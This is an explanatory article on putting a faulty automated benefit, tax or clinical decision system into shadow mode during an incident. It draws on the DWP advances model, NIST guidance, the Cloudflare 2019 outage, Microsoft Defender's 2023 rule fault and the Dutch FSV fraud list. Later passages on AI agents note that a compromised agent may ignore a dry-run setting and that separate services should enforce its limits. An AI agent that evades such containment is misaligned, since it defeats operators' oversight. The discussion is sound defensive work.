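# Shadow mode as a way to contain an automated decision system during an incident

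## Automated decisions, incidents and containment

An automated decision system is software whose output decides, or helps to decide, how an organisation treats a person's case, such as whether a claimant receives a benefit, whether a tax office opens an inquiry, or which patient a clinic calls first. Some of these systems apply rules written by officials, and others apply a model trained on past cases. Automation lets both kinds handle far more cases than a team of staff could, but it also repeats a single fault in every case that triggers it.

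When an automated decision system begins to harm people, its operator has to stop the harm. The simplest way is to switch the system off. Another is to put it in shadow mode, where it keeps processing real cases and recording its results, but those results don't influence any decision. How much shadow mode can achieve depends on where in the system the harm arises.

### One claim, step by step

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people with little or no income. New claimants who cannot cover their bills before the first payment arrives can ask for an advance of up to the estimated amount of that payment. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, describes the software used to look for fraudulent requests. The department paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the financial year 2024 to 2025,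 and estimates that fraud and error accounted for between £0 and £60 million of that total.

A request passes through five steps. First, the Universal Credit computer system sends the model the current details of the claim. Second, the model, which the department trained on the outcomes of past requests, computes a score, the probability that the request is fraudulent. (In a system of written rules, the result of a rule replaces the score.) Third, a threshold sorts requests into high risk and the rest, which determines the proposed action. No figure for the threshold is on the public record, and the department has withheld the model's design and the scale of its use under the Freedom of Information Act. Fourth, a member of staff reviews the evidence for a high-risk request and approves or declines it, while a request that no fraud control picks out goes through automatically. Fifth, the department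 stores the result. Because it trains the model on past outcomes, today's decision can affect the scores of later claimants.

The first three links in the chain do not affect the claimant, because they only produce a number on a server that nobody has acted on. The first effect comes at the fourth link, where the referral delays the payment before any official has made a decision. Requests that the model marks as high risk and staff then approve take a median of one day longer than automatic approvals. That delay is short, but claimants asked for the money because they could not wait, and the median does not show how long the slowest cases take.

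A consequential action is any step that follows from the system's output and changes a person's situation, such as a payment, a refusal, or the delay or investigation that may come before either. Adverse decisions are a narrower category, limited to decisions to refuse, cut, stop or investigate.

The department describes the human decision as its ultimate safeguard and states that the model makes no automated decisions. To keep the score from swaying its staff, it mixes in a randomly chosen control group, and the employee who reviews a referral sees no risk rating and does not know that the model produced the referral. These precautions protect the fourth link from a reviewer who might defer to the machine, but the model still influences the process because it has already picked most of the people who wait.

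That influence can fall unevenly even when every final decision is right. In a July 2025 fairness assessment, the Department for Work and Pensions found that the model was more likely to refer claimants who were not UK nationals, although staff rejected referred requests from both groups at equivalent rates. The model also referred more people in some age groups than in the comparison group of 35 to 44-year-olds, and was right about them less often. The department judged the concerns minimal and decided to keep the model running until it was retrained. An analyst who counted only wrong refusals would have missed the pattern, because it was in the referrals.

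### Written rules and learned models

The same assessment describes the advances model as the department's only machine-learning model in live service at scale, so any other automated checks the department ran at that scale in 2025 were not learned models. Many public decision systems use this older approach, in which people write the rules. For example, an official writes that a claim fails if declared savings exceed a limit, and a programmer turns that rule into code that applies it to everyone.

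Whether a system uses written rules or a learned model hardly matters to the claimant. The department reports that the delay after a referral by its model is in line with the delay its other fraud controls cause. The difference also matters less than one might expect to an operator who has to stop a harm. With either kind of system, the harm reaches people when an output becomes an action, so the operator needs to know where that happens and be able to break the connection there. The difference matters more afterwards, when somebody has to find the fault. An official can read a rule, and the same input gives the same result every time. A learned model computes its scores from many numerical weights, and reading the weights seldom explains a particular score.

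### Incidents, and why containment comes first

The vocabulary for systems that go wrong comes from computer security, where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard guide. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), uses the US legal definition of an incident as an occurrence that endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information without lawful authority, or violates law or security policy, or imminently threatens to do either. All of its examples involve an attacker, but a benefit system that refuses eligible people may have no attacker and may be running exactly as its makers installed it.

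Definitions written for AI fit that case better. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) defines an AI incident as system behaviour that departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards, by more than society or the organisation will tolerate. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) lists harms, including violations of human rights and significant breaches of legal obligations, and counts them whether they arise from a malfunction or from ordinary use. Unlike the American definition, the Australian one requires that the harm has happened. For a system that decides people's cases, it is safer to define an incident more widely, as an event in which a deployed system causes harm, breaks the law or turns out to be likely to do either, because an operator who must wait for proof of harm can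 act only after someone has been harmed.

Incident response includes containment, eradication and recovery. Containment stops further harm, and Nelson and colleagues define it as preventing an incident from expanding. Eradication removes the cause of the incident. In security, that means deleting malicious software, disabling stolen accounts and fixing the vulnerability the attacker used. In a benefit system, it would mean correcting a rule, removing a corrupt data source or withdrawing a model. Recovery returns the system to normal operation and confirms that it works. Nelson and colleagues recommend fixing the root causes before returning anything to live use.

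Containment comes before anyone knows the cause because an automated system can process many cases while people look for the fault. The British department pays about 1.4 million advances a year, or 3,800 a day. If a fault in such a system took four weeks to trace, more than 100,000 requests could pass through it. The 2012 edition of NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, since replaced, says that containment "provides time for developing a tailored remediation strategy". Nelson and colleagues write that responders at that time usually finished within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months.

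The 2012 guide also holds that responders need to know the accurate cause of an incident to contain it fully. A containment measure chosen before the diagnosis is therefore a guess about where the harm comes from, and it may be too narrow or too wide. To reduce this guesswork, NIST advised organisations to settle their strategies in advance. The main options it named were shutting the system down, disconnecting it from the network and disabling certain functions. Its criteria for choosing between them include the potential damage, the need to preserve evidence, the availability of the service and whether the measure is to last four hours, two weeks or permanently. In a benefit office these criteria conflict almost immediately, because a shutdown stops incorrect refusals but also stops correct payments and the flow of new evidence about what went wrong.

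Containment can also do damage. NIST gives the example of a compromised computer running a malicious program that regularly contacts another machine. When a responder disconnects the computer from the network, the contact fails and the program encrypts or overwrites the whole disk. Benefit software does not react this way, but people who depend on its payments lose them if it is shut down and nothing takes its place.

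Security teams have long argued about whether they may keep watching an attacker during an incident. Some redirect the attacker into a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can observe the intruder without risk to real systems. The 2012 guide classed this as a form of containment and advised against every other way of monitoring an attacker, because an organisation that knowingly lets a compromise continue may be liable for the consequences. The 2025 edition classes it as a delay to containment, calls the delay potentially dangerous and tells teams to consult their lawyers first. Under both editions, observation is defensible to the extent that the attacker can no longer do harm, and an operator who wants to keep a faulty decision system running has to meet the same condition.

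### What the operator can see and what it can stop

An operator may be able to watch a system but not stop it, or the reverse. The Japan AI Safety Institute bases its scheme for AI incidents on this distinction. Observability is how well the operator can follow the basis of the system's decisions, its internal state and its data flow while it runs. Controllability is the ability to halt or change the system's behaviour to limit the effects. The summary edition of the institute's book plots the two against each other in a grid.

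| | Operator can control the system | Operator cannot control the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator can observe the system** | Ideal: the operator understands the behaviour and can contain it | Limited control: the operator sees the fault but may be unable to contain it |
| **Operator cannot observe the system** | Limited observation: the operator can halt the system but cannot find the cause, and tends to shut down too much | Unmanaged: the most dangerous state |

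The lower left cell deserves the most attention because an operator who can switch a system off, but can't trace its decisions, is easily mistaken for one in control. Suppose a benefit system uses an earnings feed, an address check, a rule about household size and a learned fraud score, and eligible claimants begin to complain of refusals. If the system records which component contributed to each refusal, staff can compare the wrong refusals and notice that all of them relied on the earnings feed after a certain date. They can then disconnect the feed, handle the affected claims by hand and leave everything else running. If the system records only the final refusals, staff can't tell which of the four components is at fault. Disabling one may not stop the wrong refusals, and staff would learn this only from further complaints. Only stopping the whole system is certain to work, but that also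 takes the service away from claimants unaffected by the fault. A stopped system also produces no new evidence, so stopping it doesn't help the operator find the cause.

According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, security teams could isolate a device, server or account in conventional systems because the parts were fairly fixed. An AI system connects models, data and outside services so closely that responders struggle to tell where one unit ends. The institute gives the example of a language model that answers questions from a searchable collection of documents. If personal information has gotten into the collection and nobody can identify which files contain it, the operator may have to shut down the whole service.

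The institute supports this scheme with reasoning and invented scenarios, such as a call-centre system that suddenly tells every customer that returns are free, but not with measurements. Part of the reasoning fits decision systems badly, because the institute stresses that AI updates itself during operation, whereas the British advances model changes when the department retrains it. The argument about tangled components still holds, and it also applies to written rules, since a long chain of rules and data feeds can hide a fault from an operator who keeps poor records. In *AI-IRS*, a May 2026 presentation on the same scheme, Nimura (2026) recommends stopping only the affected components and letting people take over their work, so that the service continues.

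### The gap in the Australian standard

The Digital Transformation Agency's standard is the obvious place for Australian public bodies to look for guidance on containing an automated decision system, but it lists automated decision-making as out of scope, alongside robotic process automation and scripts whose steps a person could repeat. Agencies may still choose to apply it to such systems. The standard does cover AI for administrative decision-making in government, and its key terms don't define automated decision-making, so the boundary is unclear. The other exclusions suggest that the agency meant conventional automation with no learned component. On that reading, the standard covers a learned model that scores claims but not a set of rules that refuses them, although both can have the same effect on a claimant.

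The standard lists incident management among the matters that it works alongside but does not define. It still requires agencies to set up a process that gives each incident a severity level and deals with it promptly, and it recommends a mechanism for returning to the last stable version when a system fails. The Digital Transformation Agency refers agencies to the government's protective security framework and information security manual for the rules that the incident process must follow.

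## What shadow mode is and how it differs from other ways to contain a system

Shadow mode is one way to observe a suspect system without letting it do further harm. A system is in shadow mode when all four of these conditions hold:

1. Live cases go in. The system receives the same cases, at the same time and in the same form, as it would if it were deciding them.
2. The operator records the outputs, in enough detail to match each one to its case later.
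3. No output reaches anyone or anything that acts on it. This covers software, such as a program that releases payments, as well as staff.
4. Something else decides the cases. This substitute is the fallback, and it may be a member of staff, a simpler rule or an earlier version of the system.

If old or invented cases replace the live ones, the operator learns how the system behaves on those cases but not what it is doing now. If nobody records the outputs, the operator learns nothing. If an output still feeds into decisions, the harm continues. If no person or other system takes over the decisions, claimants wait without an answer, and that delay is also a consequential action.

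The third condition is the hardest to check, but there is a simple test for it. If changing the system's output in a case, with everything else unchanged, would change the decision the person gets or the day they get it, the output still has an influence. If A(x, s) is everything that happens to the person in case x when the output is s, including how long it takes, then the condition holds only if A(x, s) = A(x, s′) for every case x and every pair of possible outputs s and s′.

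### Measures that look similar

Operators have several other ways to limit the harm from a faulty system or to study it, but each fails to meet at least one of the conditions.

| Measure | What happens to new cases | Conditions that fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Shutdown** | The system receives none; a fallback decides, or the cases wait | 1 and 2, and also 4 if there is no fallback |
| **Rollback** | An earlier version of the system decides | 3 and 4 for the earlier version; 1 and 2 for the withdrawn one |
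| **Advisory mode** | A person decides after seeing the output | 3 |
| **Limited rollout** | The system decides a share of the cases and a fallback decides the rest | 3 and 4 for that share |
| **Replay of old cases** | The system processes only past cases; a fallback decides the new ones | 1 |

A person makes the decision in both shadow mode and advisory mode, but only advisory mode shows that person the system's output. A caseworker who reads "high risk" beside a claim may look harder for a reason to refuse it, so a fault in the score can still hurt the claimant.

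Rollback and shadow mode can work together. If version 5 of a benefit system starts to refuse eligible people, the operator can let version 4 decide new claims and run version 5 on the same claims in shadow mode. Staff can then compare the two versions claim by claim. The rollback protects claimants only if version 5 introduced the fault. If a wrong rule has been there since version 1, version 4 will refuse the same people.

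Replay cannot affect anyone's current claim, but it covers only cases that have already come in. *AI as an intervention*, a 2025 paper on clinical AI, distinguishes silent trials, in which a model runs unseen on current patients, from retrospective evaluation on past records. The difference matters in an incident because testing on old records will not reveal a data feed that broke this morning.

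### Where the idea comes from

Medicine has a large literature on shadow mode. Before doctors use a new model, a team connects it to the hospital's systems, lets it make predictions for current patients and hides those predictions from the staff treating them. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, call this a silent trial, also known as a silent evaluation, shadow trial or shadow evaluation. It lets the team measure how well the model performs on local patients, choose the scores that separate risk categories, and check that the model fits the hospital's workflow. *The silent trial* (2022) describes it as a bridge between the laboratory and the bedside.

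*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026) uses the term shadow mode and specifies that no output may enter the patient's record. The same precaution makes sense for a benefit office. The outputs belong in a separate log, because the next official to open a claimant's file could see any score in it.

Security software also has a form of shadow mode. Microsoft's attack surface reduction rules for Windows block behaviour that is common in malicious programs, such as an Office document launching another program. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (2025), describes three modes for these rules. Block mode stops the behaviour, warn mode produces a warning, and audit mode only shows how the rule would affect the organisation if enforced. CISA advises administrators to start a rule in audit mode, read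 the reports, and make exceptions for legitimate programs before switching it to block or warn mode for a first group of computers.

Audit mode is simple to use with a security rule because the rule is an extra check on a program that would otherwise run. A fraud check on benefit requests is similar, since most requests go through when the check has no effect. But a system that works out whether a person qualifies for a benefit has no such default. If the operator withholds its output, they have to get the decision from somewhere else.

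Developers of self-driving cars also use the term shadow mode for software that works out what it would do while a human drives. The driver is the fallback, and the developers can compare the software's choices with the driver's.

People in all of these fields mainly use the technique to test something before they rely on it. Medical researchers have not agreed on how to do even that. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a scoping review, which maps the published research on a subject. The review found huge variation in how teams run silent trials and what they measure. Some teams reported accuracy measures that were no use to clinicians, while others reported the bare minimum and gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. These trials have no formal guidelines, but McCradden, a co-author of the review, leads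 an international project called CANAIRI that is writing some. She wants silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a separate review of how clinical AI performs after development, also reports that the terminology varies. It agrees with the Adelaide team that silent evaluation isn't yet standardised, but its evidence on this point is thin. Only a few of the 18 studies it included, from 628 records screened, involved running a model silently. It also left out studies of purely administrative AI, so its findings don't cover benefit or tax decisions. Still, if hospitals use one name for different practices, readers can learn little from a public body's statement that a system is "in shadow mode" until someone has checked it against the four conditions.

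### What changes during an incident

A silent trial starts with a system that nobody has relied on yet, and doctors go on treating patients as before. In an incident, the operator instead moves a system from live use into shadow mode, which is harder in several ways.

A leak during an incident exposes the claimant to a system that the operator already has reason to think is harmful, whereas a prediction that leaks to a doctor during a silent trial exposes the patient to a model of unknown quality. The operator therefore needs stronger evidence during an incident that it has cut the outputs off.

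By the time an operator moves a system into shadow mode during an incident, people have already been hurt. The operator may have thousands of past refusals to review, and withholding new outputs doesn't help the people who were refused. A research team that ends a silent trial has no decisions to correct, because the model never influenced any.

The old way of making decisions may also be gone. In a silent trial, doctors can keep treating patients as they did before the new model. But a benefit office that automated its decisions five years ago may have moved its caseworkers to other jobs and stopped training new ones, so during an incident it may have to rebuild the manual process in a few days.

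Operators also have less time to prepare during an incident. They start with the staff and logging they already have, whereas *The silent trial* advises teams to make sure beforehand that they will see enough patients, can store the data, and have people who can assess the model and a clinical expert who can secure funding.

El Arab and colleagues describe one medical study that comes closer to an incident. In 2023, Schinkel and colleagues monitored a deployed model in real time while withholding its outputs from clinicians, and used the results to judge whether the model needed correction. However, El Arab and colleagues present this as monitoring, not a response to harm, and report that the model's performance stayed stable.

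### Who recommends shadow mode for containment

The clearest descriptions of shadow mode as a containment measure come from companies that sell related services. Glacis, which sells software for proving that AI controls worked, lists five measures from least to most disruptive to the service: reducing the number of cases sent to the model, shadow mode, disabling the AI feature, rollback and full shutdown. In shadow mode, the model still receives live cases for logging while a fallback makes the decisions. Glacis suggests using it when an operator suspects bias or poor accuracy and wants to investigate without affecting users. Petronella Tech's *From Table Stakes to Tabletop* includes shadow mode in a spectrum of ways to stop a system, and describes it as keeping the model running for diagnosis while users get a safe alternative. Neither description includes an incident in which an operator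 used shadow mode this way, so they don't show that it works.

Glacis's advice on bias or discrimination also has a gap in its logic. The company recommends shadow mode when the severity is low, disabling the feature when it is medium and a full shutdown when it is high. But if shadow mode meets the third condition, a biased score has no effect on a claimant. Severity should matter only if the operator doubts that it has cut off every output, or if the run itself does damage. Glacis gives neither reason. Its advice on privacy breaches is easier to defend, because it doesn't suggest shadow mode at any severity. A system that exposes personal data whenever it processes a case will keep doing so in shadow mode.

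Neither of NIST's guides lists shadow mode among its containment options. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends switching to another model, disconnecting outside services and rolling back, but its examples do not include shadow mode, in which the faulty model keeps running on live cases with its outputs withheld. The institute reports that NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a project on security risks from AI, calls for suspending the autonomy of compromised AI systems. An operator could do that by having a person approve each output, which would be advisory mode.

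Researchers have not filled the gap either. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, still lists playbooks for AI incidents as work to be done. Its examples include isolating a model, restricting what it can do or returning to a safe earlier version. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), comes closer. It recommends pausing the parts that act and letting the agent only simulate its steps when something looks wrong.

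CISA's page on Windows rules tells administrators to switch problematic rules back into audit mode, which is the nearest thing to an official instruction to use shadow mode as containment. A rule that was in force loses its effect but keeps producing a record. However, the instruction concerns programs on office computers, where the worst result of a faulty rule is usually that someone can't do their work. While a rule is in audit mode, the programs it would have blocked simply run, so nobody has to make decisions in its place. In a benefit system, someone still has to decide claims for housing support. An operator who wants to use shadow mode there therefore has to adapt a technique from other fields without an official procedure.

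### Two hard cases

Suppose a benefit office hides the risk score from its caseworkers, who decide each claim on the evidence. The office's software still sorts the queue by score, lowest first. On Monday there are 500 claims, and the staff can decide 100 a day. A claimant with a low score gets an answer on Monday and a claimant with a high score gets one on Friday, even if their claims are equally good and the caseworkers approve both.

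The system is not in shadow mode, because the sorting program still acts on its output. If the second claimant's score had been lower, the money would have come up to four days earlier. To meet the third condition, the office would have to order the queue by something unrelated to the score, such as the date of each claim.

This case also shows a weakness in a common explanation of silent trials. Adelaide University says in its statement that the results don't influence care because the clinical team doesn't receive them at the time of treatment. That reasoning holds if results can affect patients only through the team, but hiding an output from staff is not enough if other software can read it.

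The second case is an outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. On 2 July 2019, visitors to sites on its network began to see error pages. The company's own report, *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019), traces the failure to a new rule in its firewall, the software that blocks malicious requests. Cloudflare had released the rule in "simulate" mode, which runs a rule on real traffic without blocking anything so that the company can measure how often the rule would be wrong.

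The rule contained a badly written search pattern. When the software failed to match a piece of text, it went back and tried other ways of dividing it up, and the number of attempts grew quickly with the text's length. A simplified version of the pattern needs 23 steps to match "x=x", but 555 steps when there are twenty x's after the equals sign. The rule used up almost all the processing power of the machines that handled web traffic across Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare reported that traffic fell by 82% at the worst point. The outage ended after 27 minutes, when engineers switched off the whole firewall component worldwide. They turned it back on 45 minutes later, once they had a fix.

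The rule met all four conditions. It received live traffic and logged its results, nothing acted on them, and the existing rules still determined what was blocked. The test with different outputs doesn't reveal the problem either, because the outage would have happened whatever the rule had logged. Comparing what happens with and without the rule running does reveal it. The definition of shadow mode covers the influence of a system's outputs, but a system can also do harm by using up resources that other systems need. For example, a benefit model in shadow mode could send so many queries to a shared database that payments slowed down.

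Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019), a blog analysis of the outage, lists the sharing of machines between simulated and enforced rules as a contributing factor. Graham-Cumming doesn't include it among his eleven causes, although he explains that a rule has to execute even in simulate mode. He does include a procedure that allowed routine rule changes to go to the whole network at once. Cloudflare released its other software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing groups of customers, and releasing this rule the same way would probably have confined the damage to a small part of the network. Simulate mode protected customers only from a rule that blocked the wrong requests, so an operator that puts a suspect system into shadow mode may still need to limit the number of cases or the computing power it receives.

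### The case for shadow mode

Suppose that an operator can respond to an incident in two ways. In both, the same fallback decides every new case. In one the faulty system is off, and in the other it runs in shadow mode. If the disconnection works, new claimants get the same decisions at the same time either way, so shadow mode is no better than a shutdown at stopping the harm. Its only advantage is what the operator can learn from the continued run, and that has to be worth the risks and costs of keeping the system on. The case for shadow mode therefore rests on five premises:

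1. The operator can cut off the actions while the system runs. If one route from output to action stays open, the harm continues, and it may be harder to notice because the operator believes it has stopped.
2. The fallback does less harm than the faulty system. If 1,000 claims arrive each day and the replacement staff can decide 100, most claimants will wait for weeks. A faulty system that gets a few claims wrong might hurt fewer people than that.
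3. The continued run teaches the operator something that a shutdown would not. This is a stricter requirement than it seems, because an operator who shuts the system down can still save the incoming cases and replay them later through a copy. The live run has to add something, such as evidence of a fault in a live data feed or results that arrive in time to shorten the incident.
4. Scoring people without acting on the score does them no wrong. The system still processes their bank records or medical details, usually without their knowledge, and the operator already suspects that it is faulty.
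5. Stopping further actions is enough. Shadow mode protects the next claimant, but it doesn't restore the income of someone whose benefit the system stopped last month.

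## Cutting off the actions while the system keeps running

Shadow mode can contain the incident only if the operator can block every route from the system's output to a person's case, and a benefit system usually has several. One program pays or refuses claims as soon as the output arrives, caseworkers see a score on their screens, and another department receives a nightly list of suspicious claimants. Last week's refusals may also still be waiting to be mailed. An operator who blocks the payment program but forgets the nightly list has stopped only part of the harm.

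### The switch, step by step

Operators have no official procedure to follow, so they have to work one out from the four conditions of shadow mode. In a benefit office it could run as follows:

1. Decide who may order the switch, and let that person act on a reasonable suspicion before anyone knows the cause.
2. Block the automatic action in the program that pays, refuses or refers, so that it ignores the suspect system's output.
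3. Hide the output from staff, including scores, warning flags and the order of any work queue that depends on it.
4. Cut the feeds to other systems and agencies, and ask the recipients to set aside the outputs they already hold.
5. Hold adverse decisions that the system has made but nobody has carried out, such as a refusal letter in the print queue.
6. Set the default for new cases, meaning what happens to a claim when no output arrives.
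7. Keep recording every output in a separate log, with the case number, the time and the version of the system.
8. Check that nothing still gets through, and repeat the check later.

An office should settle the first step long before an incident, because an argument about who has the authority can easily last longer than the switch takes. *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, Microsoft's current guidance for organisations that run AI, sets a target of being able to carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, even if the root cause is unknown. Microsoft reasons that a gap in a safety filter can let thousands of harmful outputs through before a reviewer sees the first one, and that investigators may never trace the problem to a single defect.

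For the first hour, Microsoft suggests blocking known bad inputs, turning on content filters and restricting access. These actions suit a chatbot better than a benefit system, and they don't include withholding the outputs of a system that keeps running. The one-hour limit is easier to apply to a benefit system. At 3,800 advance requests a day, the British benefits department would receive about 160 in an hour. If the only person with authority to order the switch to shadow mode were away from Saturday morning to Monday morning, the system would process another 7,600, though a fault might harm only some of those claimants.

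An hour is enough for steps 2 and 5 if programmers have already built the controls. Step 4 can take much longer, because an office that has never listed who receives its outputs has to find those recipients first.

The block in step 2 belongs in the program that carries out the actions. If the operator puts it in the suspect system, the original fault or an intruder may undo it. *SoK* similarly recommends that separate services enforce the limits on what an AI agent may do, so that the limits hold even if an attacker has taken over the agent's planning.

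Steps 2 and 6 take effect at the same moment, so the default has to be ready first. If a fraud check stops producing output, claims can go through without it. But if the missing output is the amount due, some programs will read the blank as zero, and everyone would be refused, where the original fault refused only some eligible people. Claims missing that amount have to go to the fallback.

A refusal held in the queue still leaves the claimant without money, so the fallback has to decide the claim again. Held approvals can normally go out, unless the operator suspects that the system has been approving false claims.

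### Checking that the cut holds

To check the cut, an operator has to change the system's output, leave everything else the same, and see whether staff decisions change. Comparing how staff treat people with high and low hidden scores doesn't work. Caseworkers see much of the same evidence as the system, so they will refuse more of the high-scoring claims even if they never see a score.

One way to test for leaks is to create pairs of invented claims that differ only in the hidden output, send them through the office, and compare the decisions and their dates. If a leak affects a share p of claims and the pairs resemble real claims, the probability that n pairs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Getting this probability below 5% takes 59 pairs for a leak that affects 5% of claims and 299 pairs for one that affects 1%.

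The calculation assumes that the office follows the pairs for long enough. A one-day test won't catch a list that goes to another agency once a month, so step 8 includes a second check. Microsoft recommends testing under varied conditions and a watch period after each stage of the response, because a single successful test cannot verify a system whose behaviour varies. Repeating the test is still useful for a system of written rules, since the leak may depend on a timetable or a rare type of case.

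### Stopping refusals and letting approvals through

If the system is refusing eligible claimants, its approvals may still be sound. The operator can leave the approvals in force, block all the refusals and send those claims to the fallback.

Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims a day and has staff to decide 100, and its system approves 900 and refuses 100. If the operator blocks only the refusals, the staff can decide those 100 claims on the day they arrive. If the operator blocks everything, all 1,000 go to the staff, and after five working days 4,500 people are waiting, most of whom the system would have paid immediately.

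This one-sided cut is weaker than shadow mode because the outputs still affect claimants. Those with a favourable output are paid at once, while the others wait for a caseworker. The third condition therefore fails, although the worst effect of a wrong output is now a delay.

Cutting off the actions can also reveal the system's output to the staff. If caseworkers receive only the claims that the system would have refused, they know its result for every claim they get. The office could mix in randomly chosen claims, as the British department does with its advances model, but that would delay some claims that the system would have paid.

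Which actions to cut off depends on the service and the fault. In a clinic where a model decides which patients to call first, the harm comes from wrongly low scores. The clinic could keep making the early calls and have a nurse review everyone the model ranks low. If an intruder has altered a benefit system to pay false claims, the approvals are the problem. Wrong approvals can also hurt honest claimants if the office later demands the money back.

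An operator needs to know more about the fault to cut off only refusals or only approvals than to cut off both. When the first complaints all concern refusals, it makes sense to hold refusals immediately, and to hold approvals too if they also turn out to be wrong.

### The Defender incident of 13 January 2023

Microsoft had to contain a faulty security rule in this way. On 13 January 2023, customers of its Defender security software began to lose files after an update. The cause was a Windows attack surface reduction rule that blocks macros (small programs inside Office documents) from calling basic Windows functions. Woodgate (2023) explained on Microsoft's behalf in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* that the update made the rule match and delete harmless files, mostly shortcuts (the icons people click to open programs).

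Customers lost files only if they had installed one of four faulty updates and had the rule in block mode. In audit mode, the rule only recorded its matches, so the faulty detection did no damage. Microsoft told affected customers to put the rule into audit mode temporarily. It then released a corrected update, and Woodgate told customers who had followed this advice that they could safely turn block mode back on.

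Changing the rule's mode stopped further deletions, but repairing the damage took much longer. The corrected update did not restore the deleted shortcuts, so Microsoft published a script and a tool that recreated the start menu links for a large share of the affected applications, but not all. Administrators could deploy both, or deploy only the script, which then downloaded the tool. Users had to log out and in again before the changes took effect, and some had to run the tool for the taskbar a second time. By 23 January, ten days after the incident, Woodgate's post was in its 28th version and the recovery script was in its fifth.

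Woodgate also gave administrators queries for finding the damage in their logs. One query filters on a field that marks audit events, so that it lists only the events in which the rule blocked something. Another lists both blocked and audit events. Without that field, an administrator could not tell the files the rule had deleted from those it would have deleted. A benefit office needs the same mark in its log from the moment of the switch, because it will later have to find the people the system actually refused. Not every Defender licence included the search tool, and customers without it had to run a script on individual computers to identify the affected ones.

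The evidence comes only from Microsoft's own account, and the security rule made no decisions about citizens. The damage was also easier to undo than a missed rent payment. The case is still relevant because one change of mode stopped the harm before customers had the corrected software. That change was enough because the rule affected files in only one way.

### Agents in a dry run

An AI agent can act through many tools, so an operator has more routes to close. When monitoring shows something abnormal, such as a sudden rise in destructive operations, *SoK* recommends a dry run, in which the agent only simulates its steps.

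Besides the change of mode, the survey recommends withdrawing the agent's short-lived credentials, limiting its network access and preserving the session for investigators. An agent under an attacker's control may ignore a dry-run setting in its own software, but a payment service can still reject requests that lack valid credentials. *SoK* also suggests automating the downgrade, so that software pauses the agent when a measurement crosses a threshold. That could meet Microsoft's 60-minute target without anyone on duty, but a threshold set too low would interrupt a working service.

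A dry run of an agent reproduces live behaviour less faithfully than shadow mode does for a scoring model, because an agent's next step depends on the result of the last one. Suppose an agent handling benefit claims decides to ask a claimant for a missing payslip. In a dry run the letter never goes out, so no payslip arrives. The agent can stop there or continue with an invented reply, but either way the record doesn't show how it would have finished the claim.

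Even a step that only reads information may affect someone. If the agent asks an employer to confirm a claimant's earnings, the employer learns about the claim. The operator therefore has to decide for each tool whether the agent may still use it, rather than allowing every tool that only reads.

### Outputs that other people already hold

Outputs from before the switch may remain in files, lists and spreadsheets, and can keep affecting people after the system has stopped producing new ones. This happened with the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), a fraud list at the Dutch tax authority. The tax authority never ran the list in shadow mode, but it tried to restrict access in 2019 and closed the list in 2020.

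The fullest account is *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. FSV held 542,284 entries about at least 244,273 people when it closed. Some were tips from the public or reports from other agencies. Others came from rules that the tax authority ran over tax returns and benefit applications to select cases for staff to check. Until early 2018, employees bulk-imported into FSV every return selected by the rules against one kind of income tax fraud, and the import ticked the "fraud" box by default.

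An employee explained to the investigators that staff had corrected about 80% of the returns the team handled because people could not prove the expenses they had deducted. The employee accepted that an incorrect return is not the same as fraud, but said the team had assumed at the time that nobody did anything with the tick.

The tax authority did use the list, however. An entry could lead staff to check a return or benefit application by hand instead of processing it automatically. In some cases the tax authority automatically refused people a payment plan for their debts because they were in FSV. Three models for detecting risks in VAT returns also used a person's presence on the list as an indicator. When an inquiry found no fraud, two of the departments that used FSV did not normally record the result there, so the suspicion remained.

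PwC, a consultancy that studied the list's consequences on the government's behalf, found that the list had a limited direct effect in the department for private taxpayers, where staff used it to register and look up information. But PwC also found that people on the list had been affected, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

If the tax authority had put its selection rules into shadow mode in 2017, the rules would have had no effect on new returns. But a person whose return they picked out in 2015 would still have been on the list, and the tax authority could still have refused that person a payment plan. The third condition of shadow mode therefore has to cover old outputs as well as new ones, so an operator must find every place where the system has written a result and make sure that nobody acts on it.

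The tax authority's first attempt to restrict FSV closed only the old address. An internal privacy review in January 2019 had called for a new application and for temporary measures until it was ready. On 24 May 2019 the tax authority made FSV unreachable, and three days later it reopened the list at a new address for employees who needed it. Officially, the number of people with access fell from more than 5,000 to about 1,300. But technicians had only changed "fsv" in the address to "fsv2" and left the permissions unchanged, so any authorised employee who learned or guessed the new address could still get in.

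Staff meant this as an emergency measure until they could withdraw the permissions, but they never withdrew them. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that 5,123 employees had active permission in FSV on the day it closed, nine months later. A representative of the tax authority had told the investigators that the permissions had changed too, but the database showed that they had not. An operator should therefore check in the system itself that a cut has taken effect, rather than rely on the word of the people who made it.

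Copies were a further problem. Between March 2019 and February 2020, employees exported entries from FSV to spreadsheets an average of 3.4 times per working day. One employee exported all the benefit entries from 2016 to 2020 for an analyst who had no access to the list. The logs recorded who had opened which screen and when, but not whose data that person had viewed, changed or exported, so they could not be used to trace where the information had gone.

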